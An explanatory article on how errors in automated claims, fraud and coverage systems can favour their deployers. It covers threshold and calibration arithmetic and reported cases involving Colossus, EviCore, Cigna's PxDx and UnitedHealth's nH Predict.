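# When an AI System's Mistakes Benefit the Organization That Uses It

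## How an AI system's errors can favour the organization that uses it

Insurers, public agencies, banks and online platforms use automated systems to decide, or help decide, which claims to pay, whom to investigate for fraud, who gets a loan and which advertisements to take down. Some of these systems are recent AI models, and others are statistical formulas or sets of rules. They all make mistakes, and who loses, and how much, usually depends on the kind of mistake. A health insurer loses money when it wrongly pays a claim, but when it wrongly refuses one, it keeps the money and the patient bears the loss.

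An AI system's deployer is the organization that uses it on people, whether or not that organization built it. The system's error profile is how its mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives, and whom they affect. Error is one-sided when most of the harm from mistakes falls on others while the deployer gains. One-sided error does not by itself prove bad intent. It can come from a deliberate setting, a known fault that the deployer left alone, or inattention, and in some fields a very lopsided error profile is the correct one.

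### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Most such systems score each case and then apply a threshold to decide what happens to it. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents how likely something is, such as that a benefit claim is fraudulent. The agency flags every claim that scores at or above the threshold and pays the rest. An honest claim that the agency flags is a false positive, and a fraudulent claim that it pays is a false negative.

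An AI system's scores are calibrated when they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give the example of a spam filter: of the emails given a "70% chance of spam", 70% should be spam. Only many cases together can show whether this holds. A person whom an agency wrongly flags with a score of 0.7 cannot show from her own case that the score was miscalibrated, because calibrated scores of 0.7 are wrong three times in ten. The agency usually can check calibration, because it holds everyone else's records.

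Take an imaginary agency with 500 claims and two rival scoring systems, A and B.

| Score from A | Score from B | Claims | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 100 | 95 | 5 |

System A's scores are calibrated, and they stay the same whichever threshold the agency chooses. With a threshold of 0.9, the agency flags only the bottom row, which produces 5 false positives and 160 false negatives. If it lowers the threshold to 0.2, it flags four rows, which produces 155 false positives and 10 false negatives.

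System B ranks the claims in the same order as System A, but its scores are far too high. Only 30 in 100 of the claims it scores at 0.92 are fraudulent. This fault in the scores is called miscalibration. A threshold of 0.9 sounds cautious, but with B it flags the same 400 claims that A flags at 0.2.

People often confuse these two faults, and the overlap between them extends beyond the invented numbers. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that as long as higher scores go with higher true frequencies, correcting the scores and moving the threshold can produce identical decisions. A list of who was flagged therefore doesn't show which fault is present. An investigator needs the scores, the threshold and the eventual outcomes. For the same reason, showing that the scores are well calibrated doesn't answer a complaint about where the threshold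 is set.

A calibrated system can also be wrong about particular groups, because calibration is a property of averages. Suppose half of the 100 claims that A scores at 0.50 come from a town where 80% are fraudulent, and half from a town where 20% are. Overall, 50% are fraudulent, so A passes the calibration test, but every honest claimant in the second town has a score far above the town's true fraud rate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the system has given both groups the same score.

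### Whose costs set the threshold

Suppose that p is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the claim goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting the claim through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper course when

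(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

and solving for p gives the rule: act when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The standard reference for this result is Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The threshold is 0.5 when the two kinds of error cost the same, and 0.8 when a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative. The rule assumes calibrated scores, and costs can be much higher when calibration is poor. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, set the cost of a wrong automatic action at ten times that of a human review and applied the matching threshold of 0.9. The cost per item was 0.248 for a well-calibrated model, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to the data, but 0.99 for a badly calibrated one.

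The rule sets the threshold from whatever losses are entered, so a deployer that enters only its own losses can get a threshold that favours it. Suppose a wrongful fraud accusation does 900 units of damage, counting lost payments, months of dispute and the work of putting things right, and a missed fraud does 100. The threshold that minimizes total damage is 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9. If the agency bears only 25 of the 900 and the accused person bears the other 875, the agency's own best threshold is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2. The agency can then follow the textbook rule exactly and still flag people who have an 80% chance of being innocent.

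In the table, system A's mistakes cost 20,500 in total at 0.9 (5 × 900 plus 160 × 100), of which the agency bears 16,125. At 0.2 they cost 140,500, of which the agency bears 4,875. Moving from 0.9 to 0.2 saves the agency 11,250 and leaves the wrongly accused 131,250 worse off.

An organization can set a threshold that favours itself without malice or even much thought. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for any decision-maker that minimizes its own loss. Lending is a natural example, because a default loses the bank more than a repaid loan earns. Elkan's credit card example also counts only the bank's costs. It includes the annoyance of a customer whose legitimate purchase is refused, but leaves out any further harm to that customer. An organization's interests can also raise the threshold. A platform that earns money from what it fails to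 remove has a reason to demand near-certainty before acting, which is the issue with Meta and scam advertising.

A deployer can get the same effect without changing the threshold. Standard training methods aim at accuracy, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. By Elkan's theorem on training data, if a developer randomly discards three quarters of the honest examples, that cut-off corresponds to a true probability of 0.2. Anyone who inspects the finished system will see a cut-off of 0.5, which looks even-handed. Elkan recommended training on the data as they come and then calculating decisions openly from costs. He gave this advice for technical reasons, but following it would also make the system easier to audit.

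Besides thresholds, the way a firm checks and penalizes applicants can also favour the firm. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models a firm that tries to stop applicants from faking their details by choosing how often to check and how much a caught applicant loses. Applicants respond only to the product of the two, so a 5% chance of losing 80 deters them as well as a 40% chance of losing 10. But checks cost the firm money, and they sometimes flag honest people, who are hurt more when the penalty is heavier. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts everyone's losses prefers lighter penalties and more checking.

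### When a wrongful refusal is a gain

In the fraud example, the agency still lost a little, 25, from each false accusation. But wrongly refusing an insurance claim can leave the deployer better off than the correct decision would have.

Suppose an insurer refuses valid claims for $1,000 each, and one patient in ten appeals and gets paid while the other nine give up. Each wrong refusal then costs the insurer 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 on average, which is $900 less than paying the claim.

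This breaks a condition of the threshold rule. Elkan requires that a wrong decision always cost more than a right one, and shows that if this fails on one side, the best policy is to give every case the same answer. Here that answer is "refuse", whatever the score. He meant the condition to guard against badly drawn cost tables, but the table in this example is accurate for the insurer's cash flow.

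Wrongful refusal stops being profitable only if each reversal carries a penalty F large enough that 0.1 × ($1,000 + F) exceeds $1,000, which means F must be above $9,000. In general, if a share q of wrongful refusals is reversed, the penalty on a claim of size C must exceed C × (1 − q)/q. This reasoning is old in the economics of law. Polinsky and Shavell's *Punitive Damages* (1998) argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts have limited room to do this. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned a $145 million punitive award against an insurer where compensation was $1 million. It held that few awards much beyond a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, so the nine-to-one penalty in this example is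 about the limit.

One in ten is close to the actual figure for one large market, Medicare Advantage. These are private insurance plans within Medicare, the US federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nearly all their members need prior authorization, the insurer's approval before a treatment, for some services. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy organization KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. So about 9% of all denials were at least partly reversed on appeal.

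Elsewhere the share is far smaller. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Those insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims. Members appealed roughly 263,000 of the denials, and insurers upheld 66% of those, so about one denial in a thousand was reversed. At that rate, the penalty for wrongly denying a $1,000 claim would have to be near $1 million to offset the insurer's savings. That figure is too high, because many of the denials were surely correct (a quarter were for administrative reasons, which include duplicates and late filings), so the reversal rate among *valid* denied claims must be higher. The data don't show how much higher.

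The example also leaves out reviewers' time, regulators, and customers who leave, all of which restrain an insurer. Medicare Advantage insurers approved more than 90% of requests in full in 2024, which suggests that refusing everything is not their best policy. The arithmetic still shows that the incentive is towards refusal, and that ordinary appeals are too weak to cancel it because they only make the insurer pay what it already owed.

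### Lopsided error that is right

A smoke alarm sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast produces many false positives so that it produces almost no false negatives, and few people would want it otherwise. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies this idea to the body's defences. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and failing to flee from a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, then fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. At that cut-off, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms. The threshold rule gives the same result, because a false alarm wastes 100 calories, a miss loses 9,900 more than fleeing would have, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is 1%.

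The same logic applies to breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the AI-supported group in a German programme had 37.4 recalls for further tests and 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women, so more than four in five recalls were false positives. Dutch figures give an idea of the effect of moving the cut-off. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography* reports that between 1997–2006 and 2007–2016, the recall rate rose from 1.2% to 2.8%, detection rose from 5.0 to 6.6 cancers per 1,000 screens, and the share of recalls that were cancer fell from 41% to 23%. That is roughly nine extra false recalls for each extra cancer found, though other things besides the cut-off may have changed between the two decades.

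Whether a nine-to-one ratio is fair is open to argument, but the women who risk a needless recall are the same women who could benefit from early detection. A programme that publishes both rates lets them and their doctors dispute the balance. With the insurer's refusals, by contrast, patients bear the errors while the insurer keeps the savings. A skewed ratio of false positives to false negatives therefore shows little about whether a system favours the organization using it, which depends on whose losses were counted when the threshold was set.

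It also matters whether the organization had to accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. Moving a threshold makes that trade, but better scores can reduce both. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's screening programme, AI-assisted reading raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and lowered false positives from 2.39% to 1.63%. A deployer that says it can't catch real cases without its false positives should be able to say what it did to improve the scores.

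### Set, kept or unchecked

One-sided error has three possible origins, and each needs its own kind of proof.

The deployer may have *set* the direction of the errors, meaning that someone with authority chose the threshold, the training data or the list of harms and expenses to count, knowing which way the mistakes would fall. The gain alone is weak evidence of this, because an agency that chose a threshold of 0.2 may sincerely have underestimated what an accusation does to people. Proof would be a document or testimony that ties the choice to the expected gain, such as a memo that compares savings at several thresholds. Ideally, it would also show that the deployer knew of a less harmful option and rejected it. Claims software with adjustable settings, like Colossus or EviCore's "dial", raises this possibility most directly.

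In other cases nobody designed the error, but the deployer *kept* it after learning of it and being able to correct it. The relevant evidence is when an audit, a staff warning or a run of lost appeals reached someone able to act, and what changed afterwards. The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, needs careful interpretation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans within the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. A high rate may mean that the first decision was wrong, or that the doctor left out a document and supplied it on appeal. KFF also reports a suggestion from the US health department's inspector general that Medicare Advantage plans may look harder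 at appeals because an independent body automatically reviews every denial they uphold. If so, Medicare Advantage could have the highest overturn rate simply because its appeals are the most careful. Even so, a high rate gives an insurer a reason to examine its denials.

The remaining possibility is that the deployer never checked for the error. Sometimes the error starts with a default that nobody questioned. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested thresholds that maximize F1, a common accuracy measure that leaves out costs, and judged them wrong "by construction" wherever a wrong action costs more than a review.

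Such errors can then survive for years because the decision itself hides the outcome that would have exposed the mistake, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem in loans, admissions, health care and criminal justice, where the decision-maker learns the outcomes only for the people it accepted. A bank, for example, never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have come back to court. It also cites research in which testing credit algorithms only on approved applicants misstated their accuracy for all applicants.

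Selective labels can leave an honest deployer unaware of its system's errors. They can also tilt the system in the deployer's favour over time without anyone intending it, because mistakes that cost the deployer money show up in its accounts and get fixed, while mistakes that harm other people don't show up there and remain. To show that an error went unchecked, an investigator has to prove that something was not done, and the practical way is to look at what the deployer did measure. An insurer that samples paid claims for overpayment could also sample refused claims and send them to an independent doctor. If it has only done the first for years, ignorance is a poor excuse. Once the results of such a sample, or a credible complaint, reach someone who can change the system, the deployer is keeping any error it leaves in place, rather than failing to check for it.

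## Adjustable claims software: Colossus and EviCore's "dial"

Many American car insurers used a program called Colossus to suggest payments to injured people, and they could lower its suggestions across the board. EviCore, which reviews prior authorization requests for health insurers, has an algorithm with an adjustable cut-off that some insiders call "the dial". Both controls moved money between a company and the people making claims, so it is reasonable to ask who adjusted them and why.

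### How Colossus priced an injury

Pain and suffering from a car accident doesn't come with receipts, as medical bills and lost wages do, so insurers used to rely on experienced claims adjusters to judge what it was worth. Colossus replaced much of that judgement with a calculation. It dates from 1988, when an Australian government insurer that was losing money asked a software firm for a system to reduce its claim payments. That firm, later called Continuum, sold Colossus to American insurers, including Allstate, which bought it in 1993 and put it into use in 1995 and 1996. Continuum merged in 1996 with Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC), which continued to market Colossus.

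The fullest public description is in *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), a report for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. Mark Romano had been Allstate's top expert on Colossus and had managed its settings, but by then he was writing as a critic.

An adjuster chose from about 600 injury codes (7A01 was whiplash of the neck) and entered the treatment, the prognosis and other details. Each code carried severity points, and a curve converted the total points into dollars. Settlements vary from place to place, so each region had its own curve. The software gave the adjuster a settlement range, usually with a minimum 20% below the maximum. If a region's curve converted 400 points to $8,000, the range would be $6,400 to $8,000.

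The insurer supplied the dollar values. First it held a benchmark session, in which experienced adjusters agreed on values for hypothetical claims that CSC presented. Then, in a closed-file study, staff ran a sample of already settled claims through Colossus and compared its figures with what the insurer had paid. If the figures did not yield the savings the insurer wanted, it could adjust them. After that, it periodically retuned the curves using recent settlements.

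Retuning depended on the payment rate, which is the total paid on a group of claims divided by the total of Colossus's maximums for them. A rate of 1.00 means the two totals are equal. Romano and Hunter describe the simplest way to abuse this. Suppose an injury has been settling for $10,000 and Colossus's maximum is also $10,000. If the insurer sets the payment rate at 1.25 instead of 1.00, the new maximum is $10,000/1.25 = $8,000. The insurer then offers the next person with the same injury at most $8,000.

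Choosing which past claims to count has a similar effect and is harder to spot. Suppose ten claims each have a Colossus maximum of $10,000. Eight settle for $10,000, and two go to trial, where juries award $20,000 each. The insurer has paid $120,000 against maximums of $100,000, a payment rate of 1.20, so retuning should raise the maximum to $12,000. If the insurer drops the two verdicts from the sample, the rate is 1.00 and the maximum stays at $10,000. Dropping settlements well above the recommended range has the same effect. An insurer can argue that cases reach trial because they are unusual, but Romano and Hunter reply that a verdict is the ultimate measure of what a claim is worth.

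Retuning can also lower values without anyone making a further decision. If adjusters treat the maximum as a ceiling and settle claims for an average of 95% of it, the payment rate is 0.95 and the next retuning lowers the curve by 5%. With no inflation, four rounds would reduce the maximum to about 81% of its original value.

None of this covers what adjusters type in, which Romano and Hunter consider the subtler problem. In one of their examples, a radiologist and a specialist both diagnose a herniated disc. The adjuster finds no mention of a compressed spine and enters the code for a soft-tissue injury, and the recommended range falls sharply. An auditor who looked only at the curves would not detect the miscoding.

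### What the insurers were buying

Insurers could set Colossus low, but that doesn't show that any did. The best evidence of whether they did comes from a class action against CSC and many insurers. The parties settled in 2009, and Romano and Hunter put the payments to class members at over $400 million. They also collected testimony and documents that the court had released.

CSC's director of Colossus services testified that a customer who wanted to save 15% could tune the software to "potentially achieve" that. A company slide on what Colossus *really* does listed "Lowers indemnity payouts" first, and another slide gave the average saving as 19.8%. An Allstate memo described Colossus as "tuned about 20% less" than Allstate's regional offices had been averaging. CSC later advised its consultants to replace the word "savings" with a vaguer term such as "consistency". In a 2005 internal email,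 someone at CSC doubted that clients had spent millions "just to get consistent".

This is strong evidence that insurers bought and tuned the software to pay less. It doesn't establish that they paid too little, because their earlier payments may have been too generous. Allstate redesigned its claims process in the 1990s after finding that its injury payments were rising faster than inflation, medical prices and the rest of the industry's payments. But a company correcting overpayment would normally start with evidence of what injuries are worth, whereas CSC's 1996 tuning manual told customers to base the decision on "desired projected savings", along with the tuning analysis and "management philosophy".

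A rival vendor, the Insurance Services Office, told potential customers that the savings shrank to between 1% and 7% as adjusters learned which answers would produce the settlement they needed. Its own product recorded every attempt so it could alert a supervisor when an adjuster kept trying for a higher figure.

### The examination of Allstate

In March 2009, regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York opened a joint examination of how Allstate handled injury claims. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) reproduces the resulting agreement. The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on the work, reviewed over a million pages, interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees, and obtained data on nearly two million claims.

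After 18 months, the regulators reported no "institutional issues involving underpayment of claims" and no evidence that any particular tuning was improper, but they found that Allstate's managers needed to supervise the software more closely. The New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims Handling* (2010) criticized Allstate more directly for failing to tune Colossus consistently across its regions. A New York official told Hemenway, a trade journalist, that the program had been a "black box to regulators" and that its settings did not always reflect regional differences or recent settlements.

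Allstate agreed to pay $10 million, without admitting or denying fault. The money went to the states rather than claimants, mainly to train examiners in claims software. Allstate also agreed to tell claimants that it might use Colossus and to follow written rules for tuning it. Under those rules, the target is a payment rate as close to 1.00 as possible, with no more than half of closed claims settling above the recommended figure. The sample excludes claims paid at or above the policy limit and claims that paid no more than the bills and lost wages. According to Insurance Journal, Allstate responded by stressing the regulators' view that such software makes claims handling more objective and efficient.

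The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Alert! Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims* objected that regulators appeared to have ignored evidence that Allstate, on the advice of the consultancy McKinsey, set out to turn claims into a "profit center". It also objected that the examination materials were secret. Romano added that nobody had interviewed him, and that the ban on rewarding adjusters for settling above or below Colossus's figure did not cover their bosses' bonuses.

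"Ignored" may be too strong, since the agreement lists the McKinsey documents and the class-action papers among the material the examiners considered. But the examination file is confidential, so outsiders can't see what the regulators concluded from them.

The bigger difficulty is that the benchmark comes from Allstate itself. A payment rate of 1.00 shows that Colossus agrees with Allstate, and the rate would still be 1.00 if Allstate cut every payment by 20% and retuned Colossus to match. The regulators also noted that Allstate resolved over 90% of its Colossus claims within the "evaluation range", but Allstate's own staff set that range. The claims data offered little basis for comparison because they included no payments from before Allstate used Colossus. They covered claims on which Allstate had used Colossus since 1995, plus all injury claims it closed in 2008.

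The examination plan had a third phase, a review of individual claim files, which could have provided an outside check if independent adjusters had priced a sample. The regulators decided the review was unnecessary, so the agreement contains no finding on whether Allstate paid any particular claim properly. They found "no systemic underpayment", but their methods would probably have missed a uniform cut, though that isn't evidence that there was one. When Allstate bought another insurer, Esurance, in 2011, Romano and Hunter suggested a better test. If Allstate installed Colossus there, regulators could compare how Esurance valued the same claims with and without it.

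### EviCore's cut-off

EviCore belongs to the insurance group Cigna and reviews coverage requests on behalf of insurers that cover about 100 million people. In 2024 the news organization ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how EviCore's algorithm works. The algorithm scores each request on how likely it is to be approved. It immediately approves requests that score high enough and sends the rest to EviCore's nurses and doctors. The algorithm can't refuse a request, and only a doctor can issue a final refusal.

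Five former employees said that EviCore could increase refusals by raising the score below which requests go to reviewers. If reviewers see every request that scores below 95%, instead of only those that score below 75%, they will find more to refuse.

Take 1,000 imaginary requests with calibrated scores. Suppose reviewers refuse every unnecessary treatment and also, by mistake, 4% of the appropriate ones.

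| Score | Requests | Unnecessary | Appropriate | Appropriate but refused if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 550 | 0 | 550 | 22 |
| 0.90 | 160 | 10 | 150 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 25 | 125 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 35 | 25 | 1 |

With the cut-off at 0.75, reviewers see the 140 requests in the bottom two rows and refuse 68, 3 of them wrongly. With the cut-off at 0.95, they see 450 requests and refuse 114, 14 of them wrongly. The overall refusal rate rises from 6.8% to 11.4%, and wrongful refusals more than quadruple, although the medical guidelines and the reviewers' accuracy haven't changed.

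The higher cut-off also catches 35 unnecessary treatments that the lower one let through, so an insurer can defend it. But only requests that go to review can be wrongly refused, so raising the cut-off trades mistakes that cost the insurer money for mistakes that hurt patients, even if every reviewer is honest.

ProPublica also found reasons for EviCore to want more refusals. The company promised insurers that each dollar they paid it would cut their medical and other costs by $3. Under its "risk contracts", EviCore takes on the cost of a type of care. If an insurer has been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore reduces that, EviCore keeps the savings or shares them with the insurer. Former employees said that EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm, without telling clients, if it wasn't showing them enough savings, and loosened it if doctors or employers complained.

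These accounts are specific and agree with one another, but they come from anonymous former staff. ProPublica's statistical comparison is weaker evidence. EviCore wholly or partly refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas from 2021 onwards, while Medicare Advantage plans refused about 7% in 2022. But EviCore specializes in expensive and complicated care, such as cancer treatment and heart procedures, whereas the Medicare figure covers every service that needs prior authorization. The patients and the years also differ. Even a fair comparison could not show whether refusals came from a high cut-off, strict guidelines or missing paperwork, which EviCore calls the most common reason. To isolate the effect of the cut-off, an investigator would need refusal rates for the same procedures before and after someone changed it.

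Refusal rates also don't count the requests that doctors stop making. In a little over a year, requests to EviCore for heart scans under Vermont's Medicaid programme fell by 38%. Cigna, replying for EviCore, attributes such drops to doctors learning the latest evidence, while doctors say the process wears them down. Vermont officials did not think EviCore's recommendations were unfair.

Cigna said that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care", and that the teams developing them worked separately from the reviewers. EviCore said that it based decisions only on its guidelines and did not interpret them differently for different clients. These statements and the former employees' account could all be true, because the cut-off takes effect before a reviewer opens the file. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that varying the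 number of manual reviews did not appear to break any rule. He was more troubled by contracts that pay EviCore for reducing claims.

Regulators have faulted EviCore, but not over the dial. A 2018 federal audit found that EviCore had contributed to "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients by failing to keep its cancer guidelines up to date. EviCore then retrained its staff. In 2024 Connecticut fined the company $16,000 for more than 77 violations in 196 files.

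### Bulk refusals at Cigna

Cigna has also used a much simpler system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), on bills that arrive after treatment. PxDx checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the test necessary. Cigna pays automatically if it is, and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors to sign the refusal. PxDx makes no predictions, unlike EviCore's algorithm or UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing-home care.

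In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One doctor refused 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to approve a batch of 50 refusals without opening the patients' files.

PxDx's speed made small refusals profitable. Former executives said an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for a minor test was often cheaper. PxDx removed most of that expense, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Under the formula from the previous section, even if every appeal against a wrongful refusal succeeded, the penalty would have to be 19 times the claim to cancel the gain, or $6,650 on a $350 test.

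In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. It then upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer judged the test necessary, seven months after it was done.

A Cigna presentation about PxDx is the kind of document that is missing for EviCore's dial. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. In the presentation, the company estimated that adding the test to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, while creating "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test, so it chose the refusals knowing what they would save. The presentation doesn't show that the refusals were wrong, and Alan Muney, the doctor who led PxDx's development, said the aim was to stop paying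 for unneeded or even harmful care.

Cigna (2023) called ProPublica's portrayal inaccurate and said that the software was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. On its website, Cigna says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. The 94% is consistent with ProPublica's count, since 300,000 refusals would be 6% of five million claims. The offer to pay resubmitted claims suggests that some refused claims were payable but had the wrong code.

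Cigna also says the savings go to its clients, not to its profits. That makes sense for plans that employers fund and pay Cigna to run, but not for plans that Cigna insures itself. Muney told ProPublica that the system had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars".

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In its answer, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary, but again denies that it is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients say that doctors rubber-stamped the software's output, violating Cigna's duties to plan members and a California law that requires a physician to decide medical necessity. Cigna replies that its doctors did review the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information. It says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate but does not give another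 figure in the report.

On 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let them continue because Cigna itself required a human doctor to assess the need for care. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that three of the six plaintiffs dropped out because the judge accepted that they lacked standing to allege that PxDx had refused their claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider obstacle, because insurers sometimes deny that an algorithm handled a patient's claim and the patient may struggle to prove otherwise.

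A fourth plaintiff left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, so two remain. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, reports that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that its witnesses were testifying once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone whose claims PxDx refused, and a deadline in January 2027 for Cigna's opposition. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

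## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the length of nursing-home stays

Many older Americans leave the hospital for a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation until they can manage elsewhere. If they belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, the government pays their insurer a monthly amount that doesn't rise with the length of the stay, so the insurer saves money for each day the stay is shortened. naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave the hospital for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers, makes nH Predict, software that estimates how many days a patient will need in the facility. UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth in July 2019, and its parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought the company in May 2020.

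### How a forecast becomes a limit

nH Predict compares a patient with earlier ones. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, summarizes the description in a class action against UnitedHealth. The software takes the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, looks at a database of six million patients, and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date.

A March 2023 story by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health-news outlet, included on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, a smaller company called Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Herman had started looking into the subject after a source who ran nursing homes complained that the algorithm allowed patients 17 days "and then time's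 up", as he recalls in KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines*.

An estimate of 16.6 days describes a group of patients, some of whom went home sooner and others later, so it can't show whether Walter would need a shorter or longer stay. It can still help with planning, such as arranging home care or ordering safety equipment before the patient leaves. It becomes a limit when managers judge staff by how closely actual stays match it.

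STAT reported that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the projected days, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care* quotes STAT as saying that internal documents set the 1% target for 2023. STAT's summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls it an "overall target" but adds that employees had to follow the predictions almost exactly or risk losing their jobs.

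A 1% target is harder to meet when it covers fewer patients. Suppose stays average 17 days, as forecast, with a standard deviation of 10 days. Over 10,000 patients, early and late discharges nearly cancel out, and the average stay lands within 1% of the forecast about 91% of the time without anyone cutting a stay short. Over 100 patients, it does so only about one time in seven. A case manager judged on 100 patients can't reliably hit the target through good clinical judgement, but she can by ending stays on the predicted date. So a target that looks harmless for the whole company could be harmful if managers applied it to individual employees, as STAT's account suggests.

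Using forecasts as limits could also shorten later forecasts. When an insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient goes home, the records show a 17-day stay, whether or not she was ready to leave. If naviHealth adds such stays to its database, long stays will gradually disappear from it and the average will fall. Colossus had a similar problem when adjusters treated its maximum as a ceiling. Whether naviHealth updates its database this way isn't public.

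### "Used as a guide"

UnitedHealth told STAT that nH Predict is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage determinations, according to Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care*. UnitedHealth Group explains this position most fully in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the memorandum, about 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. Coordinators can approve more days, but only the company's roughly 122 medical directors, who are doctors, can refuse them. A coordinator who is unsure whether Medicare's rules still cover a stay sends the case to a medical director. UnitedHealth says the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict".

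The memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient, though the schedule is up to them. Coverage normally ends after a review, so a patient first reviewed on day 17 can lose it a week earlier than one first reviewed on day 24, even if the same careful doctor handles both. The forecast could therefore shorten stays without any doctor looking at it. EviCore's cut-off has a similar effect because it determines which requests a reviewer sees. UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires regular reassessments anyway, so someone has to choose the dates.

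The two accounts of the doctors conflict. STAT reported that naviHealth's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. The difference matters legally as well as medically. Senator Blumenthal (2025), who led an investigation of these insurers, cites a 2024 memo from the federal agency that runs Medicare. Under the memo, insurers may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but may not base the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

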